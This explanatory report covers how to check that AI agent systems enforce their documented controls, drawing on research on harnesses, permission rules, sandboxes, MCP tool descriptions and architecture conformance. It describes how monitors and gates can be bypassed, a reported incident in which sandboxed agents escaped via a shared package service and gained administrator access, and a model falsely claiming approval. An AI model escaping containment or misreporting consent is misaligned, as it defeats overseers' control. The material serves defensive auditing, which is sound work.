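# Verifying That an AI Agent System Enforces Its Documented Controls

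## What does it mean for an architecture to enforce a control?

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, such as by searching the web, editing files, sending messages or running programs. Organisations that deploy agents usually document limits on them, which engineers call controls. A control might restrict an agent to certain tools, confine the programs it starts to one folder, or require a person's agreement before anything irreversible happens. Whether a deployed system applies its controls depends on its software and is only loosely connected to whether the model behaves well. A well-behaved model can run for months in a system whose controls do nothing without anyone noticing, because the model never attempts anything the controls should stop.

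Around 1970, computer scientists began studying how to confine a program that nobody has reason to trust, and most of the vocabulary comes from their work. In a conventional system of cooperating programs, the programmers fix in advance which part calls which. But Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, point out that an agent determines the sequence while it runs, using text that mixes instructions with whatever the agent has read. Nobody can list and approve its actions beforehand, so the system has to check each action when the agent attempts it.

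### A system with four documented controls

Suppose a company runs two agents. The research agent can search the web and hand work over to the operations agent, which can send email and run shell commands (typed instructions that start programs on a computer). The company's documentation lists four controls:

- A: only the operations agent can send email.
- B: a person approves every email before it goes out.
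- C: shell commands write only inside the project folder and reach only listed hosts, meaning named machines on the network.
- D: the inventory file never leaves the company.

Each fits in one plain sentence, but they depend on quite different parts of the system.

### One tool call, from proposal to effect

An employee asks the system to find a cheaper supplier for a part and request a quote. The research agent finds a supplier and passes a note with the address to the operations agent's harness, which is the ordinary software that builds the model's prompts, runs the tool calls the model proposes and returns the results. The harness joins the standing instructions, the tool descriptions, the employee's request and the research agent's note into one text and sends it to the model.

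The model's reply contains a tool call, a structured request for the harness to run a named function with given arguments. Here it requests the mail function, with a recipient, a subject and a body. No email has been sent yet. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) stress in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that a model's internal decision to call a tool is only a proposal, which other components must still authorise.

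The harness is the first of those components. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a proposed call passes through a documented series of steps. The deploying organisation's custom checks run first. The harness then applies its own prohibitions and its rules about when to ask a person, even if a custom check has already approved the call.

Once a call clears these steps, the harness dispatches it. The tool is often in a separate program, called a server, which the harness reaches through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. The current specification's chapter on tool calls, *Tools* (Model Context Protocol, 2026), describes a client inside the agent application that requests a list of the server's tools, later sends the server a tool's name and arguments, and returns the result to the model. The model never contacts the server. In the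 example, the server holds the password to the mail account, so the server and the mail service behind it produce the effect.

A shell command takes another route. The harness examines the command's text and asks the operating system to start a program, which may start others. The operating system, not the harness, handles those programs' file writes and network connections. In its guidance on Claude Code, the University of Vermont warns that the harness's built-in file tools and the shell are two paths to the same files, and that a control on one does not automatically cover the other. MCP servers can open yet another path. *Agent libOS* (2026), which proposes a runtime for agents, notes that a locally started MCP server runs as native code under the host's own account.

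The research agent has no mail tool, but the note it handed over became part of the prompt from which the operations agent composed an email. Security engineers have long called this danger the confused deputy, where an intermediary uses its own authority for someone who lacks it. Zhou and Zhang conclude that an agent workflow needs a separate authorisation decision at each boundary. In their example, an assistant drafts a report from approved records, has another agent review it and sends it to a recipient. Permission to read the records does not include permission to show the draft to the reviewer, let alone to send it outside.

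### Permissions, sandboxes and approval gates

A tool permission is a rule about which tools an agent may call, and sometimes with which arguments. According to Anthropic, Claude Code checks deny rules first, then rules that ask a person, then allow rules, and applies the first one that matches. A narrow allow rule therefore cannot override a broad deny rule. A deny rule for a whole tool removes the tool from the model's context, while a deny rule for some uses of a tool leaves it there and blocks the matching calls. The company in the example would probably implement control A by never offering the research agent a mail tool, which works as long as the agent has no other way to send mail.

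Control C calls for a sandbox, which confines a running program instead of evaluating a request. The operating system blocks file writes and network connections outside a set boundary, whatever command started the program.

An approval gate pauses an action until a person accepts or rejects it, as in control B. Long before AI agents, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defined a "prescript" as a rule that someone must follow before gaining access, which gives a person a chance to judge whether the access is necessary.

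Teaching slides from UT Austin reduce the subject to two questions, what an agent can touch and when it must ask, but note that real products mix the two. Control D fits neither question well because it concerns information wherever it travels. Saltzer and Schroeder called this confinement, which means letting a borrowed program use data while ensuring that it cannot release them.

### Why an instruction in a prompt enforces nothing

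Suppose the developers implement control B by adding "never send an email without approval" to the operations agent's prompt. This is an advisory rule, meaning text that the model reads and may or may not follow, with nothing outside the model applying it. A policy enforcement point is the component that intercepts an action and allows, blocks or holds it. The two differ in effect only when the model goes wrong. With only the advisory rule, if the model misreads the line or gives more weight to a sentence on a web page, the harness receives a well-formed call to the mail function and runs it. The model may even write that the employee has agreed. *AGATE* (2026), a proposed defence for agents, does not accept the model's statement that an action is safe or approved as grounds for authorising it, nor does it accept tool descriptions, retrieved text or messages from other agents.

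Anthropic makes the same distinction for its own product, Claude Code. Text in a prompt or a project's instruction file influences what the model tries to do, but it doesn't change what Claude Code allows.

Standards can be advisory too. The MCP specification follows the internet-standards convention of using MUST for requirements and SHOULD for recommendations, and it uses SHOULD for a person's ability to deny tool calls. A product can therefore meet every requirement of the protocol without having an approval gate, so its use of MCP is no evidence for control B. The maintainers acknowledged in the preceding version, Model Context Protocol (2025), that the protocol cannot enforce its own security principles, and they left enforcement to implementors.

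Prompt instructions are still useful because they can make an agent attempt forbidden actions less often. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, Nvidia, several universities and elsewhere, accepts that a robust model reduces the burden on other defences but argues that security must not rest on the model alone.

A second model that reviews the first one's calls is harder to classify. In one Claude Code mode, for example, a classifier reviews actions in place of the person. If its refusal stops a call, the classifier is part of a real enforcement mechanism, but its judgement is statistical. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) describes a hypothetical monitor that correctly refuses unauthorised requests 99% of the time, and notes that an attacker can exploit the remaining 1%. An auditor therefore has to check both whether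 the classifier's refusals stop calls and how reliably it refuses the right ones.

### The reference monitor and what it rests on

The usual standard for enforcement comes from James P. Anderson's 1972 report on computer security for the US Air Force. It describes a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of what the user may do. Anderson's panel required that the mechanism be tamper-proof, that the system always invoke it, and that it be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Without complete analysis and testing, nobody could know that the check works and that nothing bypasses it. The panel had little faith in attack exercises as a substitute, because a system's security is still unknown after a team of testers fails to break in.

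The panel applied these requirements to a contemporary commercial computer. Hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but the program relied on a large supervisor program for input and output, and most of the supervisor ran without that memory check. The system therefore did not always invoke the check. The supervisor itself could not serve as the monitor because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyze completely. An agent's harness arguably occupies the supervisor's position because it uses its own privileges to carry out actions for a party that nobody should trust.

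Saltzer and Schroeder gave the requirement of constant invocation the name it still has, complete mediation. The system must check every access to every object for authority, with no other route to the same effect. This requires a dependable way to identify the source of every request. Control A depends on such identification, because if both agents reach the mail server with one shared key, the server cannot distinguish them. Saltzer and Schroeder also advised scepticism towards any shortcut that remembers the result of an earlier check. Claude Code offers such a shortcut when a person answers a shell command's approval prompt with "Yes, and don't ask again", which saves a rule that applies to later sessions in the same code repository. The rule is convenient, but it means the person has approved a pattern of actions once, which is weaker than approving every action.

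Modern designs split the monitor into a policy decision point, which evaluates the policy, and an enforcement point, which intercepts actions and applies the decision. Engineers can test a decision point in isolation by sending it requests and comparing its answers with the correct ones, or, if the policy is written in a formal language, by proving properties of the policy. Testing an enforcement point requires looking for ways to bypass it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* allows one reference monitor to span several enforcement points, such as a gateway for tool calls and a proxy for outgoing network traffic, provided that together they mediate every security-relevant action before it runs.

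Deciding where to place those points is difficult. A check on tool calls can inspect the recipient and body of an email, but not what happens inside a program started by a shell command. The operating system handles every write and connection that program makes but has no information about what they mean. The position paper calls this a semantic gap and lists it as an unsolved problem.

The trusted computing base is the set of components that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold. A smaller base is better, but agent systems seldom have a small one. The base of *Agent libOS* includes the Python interpreter, the storage system, the host's operating system, and the human operator when accepting an approval. *AGATE* depends on its own policy checker, a harness that actually intercepts calls, and a channel that delivers genuine approvals. The model is outside the base, and the position paper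 also treats it as a possible attacker, so every interface the model can reach must withstand hostile use. Claude Code, for instance, keeps saved approvals in a settings folder inside the project where the agent works, and it gives that folder special protection against writes.

### Four claims in one sentence

To say that a system enforces a control is to claim that a mechanism exists, every relevant action reaches it, it decides correctly, and its decision takes effect. Any one of these four claims can be false while the other three are true. A forbidden attempt that the system blocks doesn't disprove any of them, though it may be worrying evidence about the model.

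A configuration can appear to contain a control that no mechanism enforces, and an auditor who read only the configuration would count it as a control. Anthropic's documentation warns that a file named .claudeignore has no effect, though a developer might well expect it to hide files from the agent. It also describes folder restrictions written for the search tool that the harness accepts but never applies to searches.

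The position paper describes a serious case of actions that never reached the enforcement mechanism. During internal training and evaluation at OpenAI, with some model-level safeguards switched off, agents ran in separate sandboxes with restricted network connections. A shared service for downloading software packages could make outgoing requests for them. The agents used it, compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. The paper attributes this partly to incomplete mediation and denies that the incident shows containment is hopeless. Critics reply that a capable enough agent will always find some such gap. One incident cannot settle that dispute, but this one shows that restricting direct connections gives little assurance until someone has also examined the shared services agents can use.

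A mechanism can also check an action and still fail because its policy is wrong. Claude Code once required approval for many shell commands that could send data to unknown destinations, but its list of exceptions included a network utility that could send data out. Researchers demonstrated a leak through that utility, which the gate checked but wrongly exempted. This was one of eleven attacks in the position paper, which finds incomplete mediation in three of them and a failure to control information flow in all eleven. The cases were selected as representative, so the counts indicate what kinds of failure occur but not how often.

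Finally, a correct decision may have no effect. *AGATE* intercepts calls at selected boundaries where the harness supports it. At a boundary where a monitor can only observe, a refusal is logged but the action still goes ahead. Conditions can also change between the decision and the action. Zhou and Zhang describe a message that stays in a queue after someone withdraws its approval. Claude Code guards against a related problem with files by confirming, when a tool opens a file after the permission check, that the path still leads to the location the check approved.

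Control B is a short sentence, but checking that the system enforces it takes a lot of work. Someone must find the approval gate in the code, not just in the prompt. The operations agent also has a shell, so a gate on the mail function alone may miss email sent by a shell command. The approver must see the real recipient and the full text to make an informed decision, and the email sent must be the one the approver read.

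Control A is hard to enforce mostly because the caller is hard to identify, and control C mostly because some programs run outside the sandbox and some listed hosts pass requests on. Control D is the hardest of the four. The contents of the inventory file could leave as an attachment, as a paraphrase in the body of an email, inside a web search, or through a program that the shell started. Model Context Protocol (2026) notes on its official blog that risk belongs to the whole session in which a user combines tools, not to any single server. A check that recognises the file may fail to recognise a summary of it. Once a model has read the file along with other text, the only safe assumption at present is that everything it writes afterwards may contain part of the file. A company that acted on that assumption would have to stop most of the operations agent's outgoing email.

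## Which documented rules have any mechanism behind them?

An auditor can often tell whether a control has any mechanism behind it by reading, without running anything. But documentation makes this easy to get wrong, because a rule that the harness applies and a rule that only the model reads may be on adjacent lines of the same file, in the same imperative wording.

### Turning a sentence into a testable claim

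A documented rule becomes testable when someone specifies who it applies to, the action, the target, the condition, and whose approval would make the action acceptable. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, uses all of these except the first. A control matches a written rule only if it covers the same action, the same target, the condition that makes the action wrong, and the person who must approve it. A control that works only by also blocking many safe actions does not count. Systems with several agents also require specifying the actor, because a rule may apply to only some of them. In the example company, control A forbids the research agent something that it allows the operations agent.

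The auditor then looks for a mechanism that has access to all five parts when the decision is made. This check gives very different results for two of Yan's examples. In the left-hand example, the command uploads a software package to a public registry.

| Part of the rule | "Never run npm publish" | "Never put customer secrets in logs" |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | The coding agent | The coding agent, and perhaps the programs it writes |
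| Action | Running one named command | Writing text |
| Target | A public package registry | Anything that serves as a log |
| Condition | None | The text contains a customer's secret |
| Approver | Nobody | Nobody |

A deny rule in Claude Code can enforce the publishing rule. The harness has the text of the command before anything runs, and the rule has no conditions or exceptions, so the command's name is enough to decide whether to block it. To enforce the logging rule, some component would have to recognise a customer's secret in arbitrary text and identify which files or outputs are logs. None of Claude Code's built-in controls inspects content in this way. The leak may also happen much later, when a program the agent wrote runs on another machine without the harness.

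Small changes in wording can change whether a rule counts as having a matching mechanism. "Run npm publish only when cutting a release" concerns the same command, but the harness has no information about whether a release is under way. A deny rule would block legitimate releases, and an ask rule would interrupt every time, so Yan treats this as a partial match and rejects it. But Yan counts "commit and push only when asked" as a full match because an ask rule puts the question to a person. One could fairly object that the person would also know whether a release is under way. Such disagreements affect the final numbers more than sampling error does.

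### Security rules in 481 instruction files

Developers write many of their rules for Claude Code in a file called CLAUDE.md, which the harness loads as text for the model. In August 2026 Yan searched GitHub for files with that name and kept one from each of 481 projects. A program split the files into lines or sentences and retrieved those containing words such as "must", "never", "only" or "do not", which gave 4,661 candidate segments. A language model then marked 870 of them as security-related, meaning that ignoring them could cause a security or privacy harm. For 144 of those, or 16.6%, it named a built-in control that could apply the rule.

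"Built-in" here means any control in Anthropic's documentation that a developer can configure without writing code, such as permission rules, permission modes and sandbox settings. Yan left out hooks, the custom checks that run before a tool call, because they need programming or a model's judgement. A later audit of this list found three errors, including one about a network setting that does less than its name suggests, but none changed a label.

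The model's figure is too high, partly because its instructions told it to count doubtful cases as matches. Two security practitioners labelled 180 of the segments without seeing the model's answers or each other's. After they resolved their disagreements, their labels supported only about 35% of the model's matches, weighted for how the sample was drawn. On this strict standard, 4.4% of the security rules had a matching control (95% confidence interval 2.6% to 6.7%). One practitioner's looser reading, which accepted any control that could target the right command, file path or web domain, gave 14.3%. Yan therefore reports a range of about 4 to 16% and treats 4.4% as the primary estimate. Before resolving their disagreements, the practitioners agreed about matches on 111 of the 115 rules that both considered security-related. Because they followed the same written guide, their agreement shows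 that other people could reproduce the labels, but not whether the guide defines a match correctly.

The practitioners rejected four kinds of matches. Some rules had a condition that no pattern can express, as in the release example. Others depended on content instead of location. Enforcing "never commit secrets", for example, would require reading what the agent is committing. A third group depended on meaning or on the state of the system, such as a rule that one part of a program may read a certain value but never write it. The rest concerned the flow of data, such as a rule that only calls to a language model may leave the network. Control D in the example company, which forbids the inventory file from leaving, is also of this kind.

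The figures cover only the rules that the word search retrieved. A practitioner read 50 of the files in full and found 95 eligible security rules, of which the search had caught 63 (66.3%). It tended to miss flat statements, rules split across headings, and rules that used other words. Nobody knows whether the rules it missed have matching controls at the same rate. The sample also leans towards small, recent projects, and 58% of them had no GitHub stars, a mark of other users' interest. When Yan ran the same model on a second collection of CLAUDE.md files, its estimate rose from 16.6% to 25.1%, with no human labels to correct it.

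Yan measured whether Claude Code offers a control that matches each rule. The study did not examine whether any project had switched the control on or configured it correctly, or whether the control works. The share of rules that built-in controls fully enforce in practice therefore cannot be higher than the share with a match. A team might still enforce an unmatched rule with a hook, automated tests, or restrictions on the server that stores the code, none of which the study covered.

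A rule's phrasing doesn't indicate whether it has a matching control, either. By the model's count, 23% of the rules with "never" as their first rule word had one, against 19% for "do not" and 7% for "must", and the uncertainty ranges overlap. Yan calls CLAUDE.md a "write-only" channel because a developer who writes a rule there gets no signal about whether anything will apply it.

### How often agents follow advisory rules

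When no mechanism enforces a rule, whether it is followed depends on the model. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) measured how far coding agents follow such instructions in real projects. The study compared 621 versions of instruction files written for GitHub Copilot, Claude Code and OpenAI Codex with 6,541 commits (recorded sets of changes) that agents made in the same projects while those instructions were in force.

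A language model extracted 14,902 candidate instructions, and the researchers kept the 6,552 that were explicit, that an agent could act on, and that would leave evidence in the changed files. An instruction to run a code-checking tool, for instance, is clear but leaves no such evidence. Another model wrote small programs to test compliance. For 4,123 instructions, the researchers obtained a program that passed at least two test cases and largely agreed with an independently generated one. Only 2,053 of these instructions could be matched with a commit that changed the right type of file.

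The mean compliance rate across those 2,053 instructions was 59.8%, but few instructions were near it. Agents followed 54.4% of them in every relevant commit, 37.3% in none, and 8.3% in some. Small numbers of commits explain some of this split, since half of the instructions had three or fewer relevant commits and about a quarter had exactly one. Yet even among instructions with at least five relevant commits, 86.2% were followed either always or never. Mean compliance was 66.0% for Copilot, 52.2% for Claude Code, and 51.2% for Codex. Voria and colleagues don't attribute that gap to the agents themselves, because the three products' files also contain different kinds of instructions.

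One of the researchers checked 94 of the measuring programs by hand and found that only 67 (71.3%) tested what the instruction required. The most common mistake was to treat an example in the file as a literal requirement, which makes a program too strict. A program that requires one particular file name will fail every commit, so some of the instructions that agents "never" followed probably reflect faulty tests. Other flaws make the programs too lenient, because many of them report compliance whenever they find no evidence of a violation. Voria and colleagues call their non-compliance figure a floor in one passage but say in another that they cannot quantify the net effect of the errors. The second statement is safer to rely on.

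Most of these instructions concern coding style, testing and documentation. Only 18 of the 2,053 were about security, far too few to show how agents treat security rules in particular. Still, because of the all-or-nothing pattern, finding that agents follow a handful of advisory rules gives little reason to trust that they follow the others. No agent in the study came close to the reliability people expect of a control.

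### Tool descriptions as claims about code

Besides the instruction files that tell an agent what to do, some tool descriptions also contain statements about controls. The model uses these descriptions to choose tools, without access to the code. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports on a tool, found in a collection of MCP servers, that submits orders to a cryptocurrency exchange. Its description says that a confirmation prompt requires the user's explicit approval before the order goes through, but the code submits the order directly. A harness might still ask the user first, but anyone relying on the description for control B would be relying on a step that is missing from the server.

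The researchers define the problem formally. A tool is a pair T = (D, C), where D is everything the model can read about it (its name, its input format and its description) and C is the code. Φ stands for what the tool does and Ψ for its effects on its surroundings, each in a claimed and an actual version. A tool has a description-code inconsistency when

(Φ_claim ≠ Φ_act) or (Ψ_act ⊈ Ψ_claim).

A tool is inconsistent with its description if its function differs from the described one, or if running it has an effect that the description does not disclose. The definition deliberately allows a description to list effects that never occur, but the actual and described functions must match exactly.

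Four subtypes of mismatch concern a tool's function. If a tool's description reads "search local files by name" but its code also searches cloud storage, the tool has undeclared functionality. If the code deletes the files, the functionality is misclaimed. If the description mentions cloud storage but the code searches only local files, the functionality is overclaimed. A description as vague as "process local files" is ambiguous because it doesn't specify a function to compare with the code. The other three subtypes are undisclosed side effects: heavy resource use, lasting changes to the system, and transfers of sensitive data to outside parties.

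Shi and colleagues built a detector, DCIChecker, that works in two stages. It first uses conventional program analysis to find each tool in a server's code, extract its description, and follow the calls from the tool's main function up to three levels deep. It bundles the main function with its helper functions and any sensitive operations, such as network requests. In the second stage, a language model compares this bundle with the description twice, once to judge whether the two are consistent and once to judge whether they are inconsistent. If the two answers differ, even only about the subtype, DCIChecker prompts the model again to weigh the reasons given for each and decide.

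Asking both questions makes a large difference. On 400 real tools that people had checked by hand, the consistency question alone caught only 47% of the inconsistencies. The opposite question caught all of them, but about a fifth of its reports were false alarms. The full procedure caught 97.46% of the real inconsistencies (recall), and 96.00% of its reports were correct (precision).

That figure somewhat overstates the detector's recall. The 400 tools were split evenly between those DCIChecker had flagged and those it had passed, but in the full collection it passed about eight times as many as it flagged. The reviewers found five missed inconsistencies among the 200 passed tools. At that rate, the full collection would contain nearly 400 missed inconsistencies, and recall would be about 83%. Five cases are too few for a precise estimate, but they suggest that the detector's count is, if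 anything, too low.

Shi and colleagues ran DCIChecker on 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers written in Python. It flagged 1,907 tools as inconsistent with their descriptions, which is 9.93% of all the tools and 11.20% of the 17,030 that had descriptions. About 35% of the servers had at least one inconsistent tool, but fewer than a tenth of the servers accounted for 60% of the cases. Overclaimed functionality was the most common subtype, at 35.4% of cases, and undisclosed side effects made up about a quarter. One tool, described as converting PDF files locally, uploads them to an outside service. If a company approved this tool under control D based on its description, no permission rule on the tool's name could correct the mistake.

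Agents also load skills, which are packages of instructions, scripts and settings for a particular kind of task. Skills are harder to check because a sentence in one can be either a description or part of the procedure. *SkillConsist* (Meng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) separates these two roles, then builds one graph of what a skill declares and another of what it implements. It compares the graphs to find conflicts, declared behaviour with no implementation, and implemented behaviour with no declaration. Human reviewers found at least one such inconsistency in 259 of the 500 most downloaded skills on ClawHub, a public registry.

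On those skills and 133 more from a security benchmark, the system achieved an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 87.93% for deciding whether a skill contained any inconsistency, but only 62.52% for locating it. Cases where something was missing were harder. A checker must search everywhere an implementation could be before reporting that a declared behaviour has none, so Meng and colleagues require a record of a complete search before the system makes that report. When they removed this requirement, false positives in locating inconsistencies rose from 278 to 5,039. An auditor needs the same kind of record to conclude that a control has no mechanism. The system reports nothing when it cannot complete a search, so the absence of a finding does not prove that a skill is consistent.

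### How many inconsistencies matter at run time

In *Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether these common inconsistencies often cause agents problems when they run. They audited 575 skills and confirmed 1,182 inconsistencies by hand. About two thirds of the skills had at least one. Their definition is broader than Shi and colleagues' because it includes contradictions between two documents and wrong assumptions about the environment where a skill runs.

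For 49 of the inconsistencies, the researchers built a task whose most direct solution would encounter the defect. Three models attempted each task with no skill, with the original skill, and with a copy in which only that defect had been repaired. A fixed program scored each result by the share of checks it passed. Repairs raised the average score of Claude Haiku 4.5 from 0.741 to 0.877 and that of Qwen3.6-35B from 0.707 to 0.792. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained only 0.023.

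The models read the skill in 97.1% of the 441 paired runs, so the gap reflects differences in how they responded to it rather than in exposure. In 97 runs (22%), the model acted on the defect and failed in a way that the repaired skill avoided. These failures occurred in 12% of DeepSeek's runs and 30% of Haiku's. Documentation that described a capability missing from the code caused 41 of them, more than any other type of defect. In another 155 runs, the model acted on the defect but still passed the relevant checks. In 28 runs where the model failed the relevant checks both with and without the repair, the repaired skill produced more failed checks than the original.

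Fan and colleagues conclude that the number of inconsistencies is a poor guide to risk. This seems right for ordinary defects, which may cause trouble less often in everyday use than in the study, where the researchers designed tasks to trigger them. The conclusion applies less well to controls, because the study's scores measure whether the agent produced the right result. If a skill describes an approval step that its code lacks, the agent may finish the task correctly, and perhaps sooner, without anyone's approval, and the run would count as a success. A model's ability to work around bad documentation therefore doesn't show that a missing safeguard is harmless. An auditor should rank inconsistencies by what they would permit as well as by how often they spoil a task.

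### Generating checks from written rules

Developers can build mechanisms for some rules that lack them. In Yan's study, the model classified 446 of the 870 security rules, about half, as checkable with extra code, though no human verified the classifications. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) describes a system that writes such code automatically from instruction files.

ContextCov splits a file into separate rules and keeps the headings above each one, since "use pytest" under "Backend" and "Testing" should not apply to the whole project. A language model rewrites each rule as a self-contained sentence and assigns it to one of four types. Rules about commands become wrappers that can refuse a command before it runs. Rules about code become searches for forbidden patterns, and rules about structure become tests on a map of the dependencies between parts of the program. Rules that call for judgement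 about a design go to a language model, which can only issue warnings.

Sharma tested ContextCov on 300 programming tasks from 12 established projects. The tasks predated agent instruction files, so a model wrote the files from the projects' guidelines and settings. ContextCov turned the files into 788 checks, which reported 5,435 possible violations in the existing code. People reviewed a sample of 384 and judged 82.81% correct. The review did not measure how many violations the checks missed.

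Agents that received feedback from the checks finished 88.3% of the tasks without a violation, compared with 67.0% for agents with the instruction file alone and 50.3% for agents whose work was criticised by a second model. The agents that received feedback from the checks also solved slightly more of the tasks than those with the file alone, 57.3% against 53.0%.

The compliance figures need some caution because they come from ContextCov's own checks. Agents that had spent up to five rounds correcting whatever those checks reported would naturally do well on them. When Sharma had the critic model review the final results, it found no violations in 30.1% of those produced with ContextCov and 29.2% of those produced with the file alone, which is practically the same. Sharma suggests that the critic flags different problems than the checks do. That may well be right, since work that passed the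 critic's review was no more likely to solve the task. But the improvement still appears only on the checks that the agents were trying to pass.

Automatic translation also requires deciding what a vague rule means. ContextCov interprets such rules strictly, so "use pnpm" (a program for installing software packages) becomes a ban on three alternatives throughout the project. Sharma argues that the false alarms are acceptable because developers can correct them, whereas missed violations accumulate unnoticed. The checks are readable code, so a developer can at least compare the ban with the rule's intended meaning.

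Sharma says explicitly that ContextCov is not a security sandbox. It assumes that the instructions come from trustworthy people and that the agent makes mistakes but is not malicious, so it has a weaker standard to meet than Anderson's reference monitor. Of the 788 checks, 93 rely on a model's judgement and can only warn. A rule such as "never put customer secrets in logs" would have the same limit wherever deciding what counts as a secret requires judgement.

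## Does the built system match the documented architecture?

An auditor can compare one tool's description with its code without knowing the rest of the system. But Control A in the example company, under which only the operations agent can send email, depends on how the parts of the system connect. A developer could break it by adding one line to a file unrelated to email. To check it, an auditor has to compare the documented structure with the code's structure, which software engineers call architecture conformance analysis.

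Built systems tend to drift from their documented architecture. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory* (2026), which compares architectural claims in agents' instruction files with the code, notes that open-source projects seldom update their architecture documents and often leave them to a single maintainer. An old diagram may therefore not match the current system.

### Comparing a drawing with the code

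Murphy, Notkin and Sullivan (1995) set out the standard method in *Software Reflexion Models*. An engineer draws the intended system as boxes and arrows. A tool extracts the actual connections from the code, such as which functions call which others. The engineer then maps files or functions to boxes, and a program uses this mapping to turn each extracted connection into an arrow between boxes.

Let H be the set of arrows in the drawing, S the set of connections (x, y) in the code, and m(x) the set of boxes to which the mapping assigns the code element x. The arrows that the code implies are

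L = the union of m(x) × m(y) over all (x, y) in S.

Comparing H with L gives three results:

- convergences, H ∩ L: arrows in both the drawing and the code
- divergences, L \ H: arrows only in the code
- absences, H \ L: arrows only in the drawing

An audit of the example company might find one of each.

| Connection | In the drawing | In the code | Result | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations agent → mail function | Yes | Yes | Convergence | As documented |
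| Research agent → mail function | No | Yes | Divergence | Control A fails |
| Operations agent → approval gate | Yes | No | Absence | Control B has no mechanism |

A control that forbids a connection fails through a divergence, and a control that requires a step fails through an absence.

Murphy and colleagues illustrated the method on NetBSD, an operating system with about 250,000 lines of code. A developer who knew similar systems, but not this one, drew a diagram of how they expected its memory management to be structured. The extraction tool found more than 15,000 calls, and a seven-line mapping was enough to compare them with the diagram. In one divergence, the file system called the component that moves data between memory and disk, which the developer concluded was a deliberate optimisation. In another program, divergences revealed modules that broke the intended layering. A 6,000-line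 subsystem from an industrial partner matched its design completely.

When the code diverges from the architecture drawing, someone has to decide which is wrong. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory* cites earlier work in which architects often changed the drawing. That is harmless when the divergence is an optimisation, but changing the drawing to remove a divergence from control A would withdraw a promise to whoever relies on that control.

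Convergence is weaker evidence than it may seem. A single call is enough to produce an arrow, so the arrow to the approval gate converges even if one of the ten places that send email skips the gate. The comparison is also purely syntactic, as Murphy and colleagues point out, so it would give the same result if the code called the gate and ignored its answer. Code that the engineer leaves out of the mapping contributes no arrows, because m(x) is then empty. The NetBSD developer deliberately mapped only the subsystems of interest. In an audit, leaving a mail library unmapped could hide a connection that bypasses the gate, so the list of unmapped code deserves as much attention as the list of divergences.

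### Adding security promises to the diagram

Data flow diagrams show processes, stores of data, outside parties, and the information that passes between them, but their boxes and arrows cannot express a requirement such as "this component encrypts the password before storing it". *Checking security compliance between models and code* (Tuma, Peldszus and colleagues, 2022) extends the diagrams to include such requirements. The designer marks confidential data and attaches contracts to processes. A contract states that a process encrypts its input, decrypts it, forwards it, or joins it with other data.

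The software suggests a mapping by comparing names and data types, and a person accepts or rejects each suggestion. On five open-source Java projects, about half of the first suggestions were correct on average. After several rounds of corrections, precision reached 87.2%.

Once the mapping exists, the software checks each contract in the code. For encryption and decryption, it looks for at least one call to a known cryptographic function in the process's code. For forwarding and joining, it traces which data enter and leave that code, then tries to match each traced flow to one specified flow. An unmatched specified flow is an absence, and an unmatched traced flow is a divergence.

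Tuma and colleagues tested the checks on two of the projects, a password store for a programming tool and a hospital records system. They had drawn four diagrams from the code, so the code initially fulfilled every contract in them. They then added contracts that the code did not fulfil and counted how many the checks reported.

| Contract | False contracts added | Reported | Missed | Precision | Recall |
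|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt or decrypt | 200 | 189 | 11 | 100% | 94.5% |
| Forward or join | 232 | 152 | 80 | 79.6% | 65.5% |

Low precision makes an auditor spend more time on false alarms, and low recall makes a clean result less reliable. Suppose an auditor initially thinks a contract is as likely to be missing as present, and the check never flags a contract that the code fulfils. If the check reports nothing, the chance that the contract is missing falls to about 1 in 20 for encryption or decryption, but only to about 1 in 4 for forwarding or joining. A clean result for forwarding or joining is therefore not enough to sign off on without reading the code.

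The misses were also unevenly spread across the diagrams, which the averages don't show. All 11 missed encryption and decryption contracts were in one diagram of the hospital system, which uses the same function for both operations and chooses between them with a parameter. The check found the function and accepted it for either contract, and running it again would miss the same 11. For forwarding and joining, recall ranged from 82.7% on one hospital diagram to 6.7% on one diagram of the password store, where the check caught 1 of 15 false contracts. Recall was low there partly because the password store holds most of its sensitive data as plain strings of text, and the check relies on data types to tell items apart. Agents pass nearly everything to each other as text, so the lowest figure is probably the most relevant to them.

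The experiment altered the diagrams but not the code. It therefore measured how well the checks detect documented safeguards that the code lacks, and it gives only indirect evidence about whether they would detect a developer removing a safeguard from working code. The encryption check would miss such a removal whenever the same process still contained another call to a cryptographic function.

Tuma and colleagues also used the diagrams to specify, for an existing leak detector, where confidential data originate and where they may legitimately go. This reduced the detector's false alarms by 57% on average. Control D, which keeps the inventory file inside the company, would need the same information, because the code alone doesn't show which file the company considers confidential.

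### Testing whether a check guards every route

Finding the unguarded tenth place in the example, when the other nine are guarded, requires a different analysis that examines every route to an operation. There is a precedent in Linux, whose developers had placed hooks by hand throughout the kernel, the core of the operating system. At each hook, a security module could allow or refuse an operation. In *Using CQUAL for Static Analysis of Authorization Hook Placement*, Zhang, Edwards and Jaeger (2002) tested whether a hook always ran before a sensitive operation.

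They used a type checker, a program that reports when code passes the wrong kind of value to a function. Scripts labelled each sensitive object, such as a file or a network socket, as "unchecked" where a function first declared it. Passing through a hook changed the label to "checked", and functions that performed sensitive operations accepted only checked objects. Without running the kernel, the type checker then reported an error wherever an unchecked object could reach such a function through any chain of calls.

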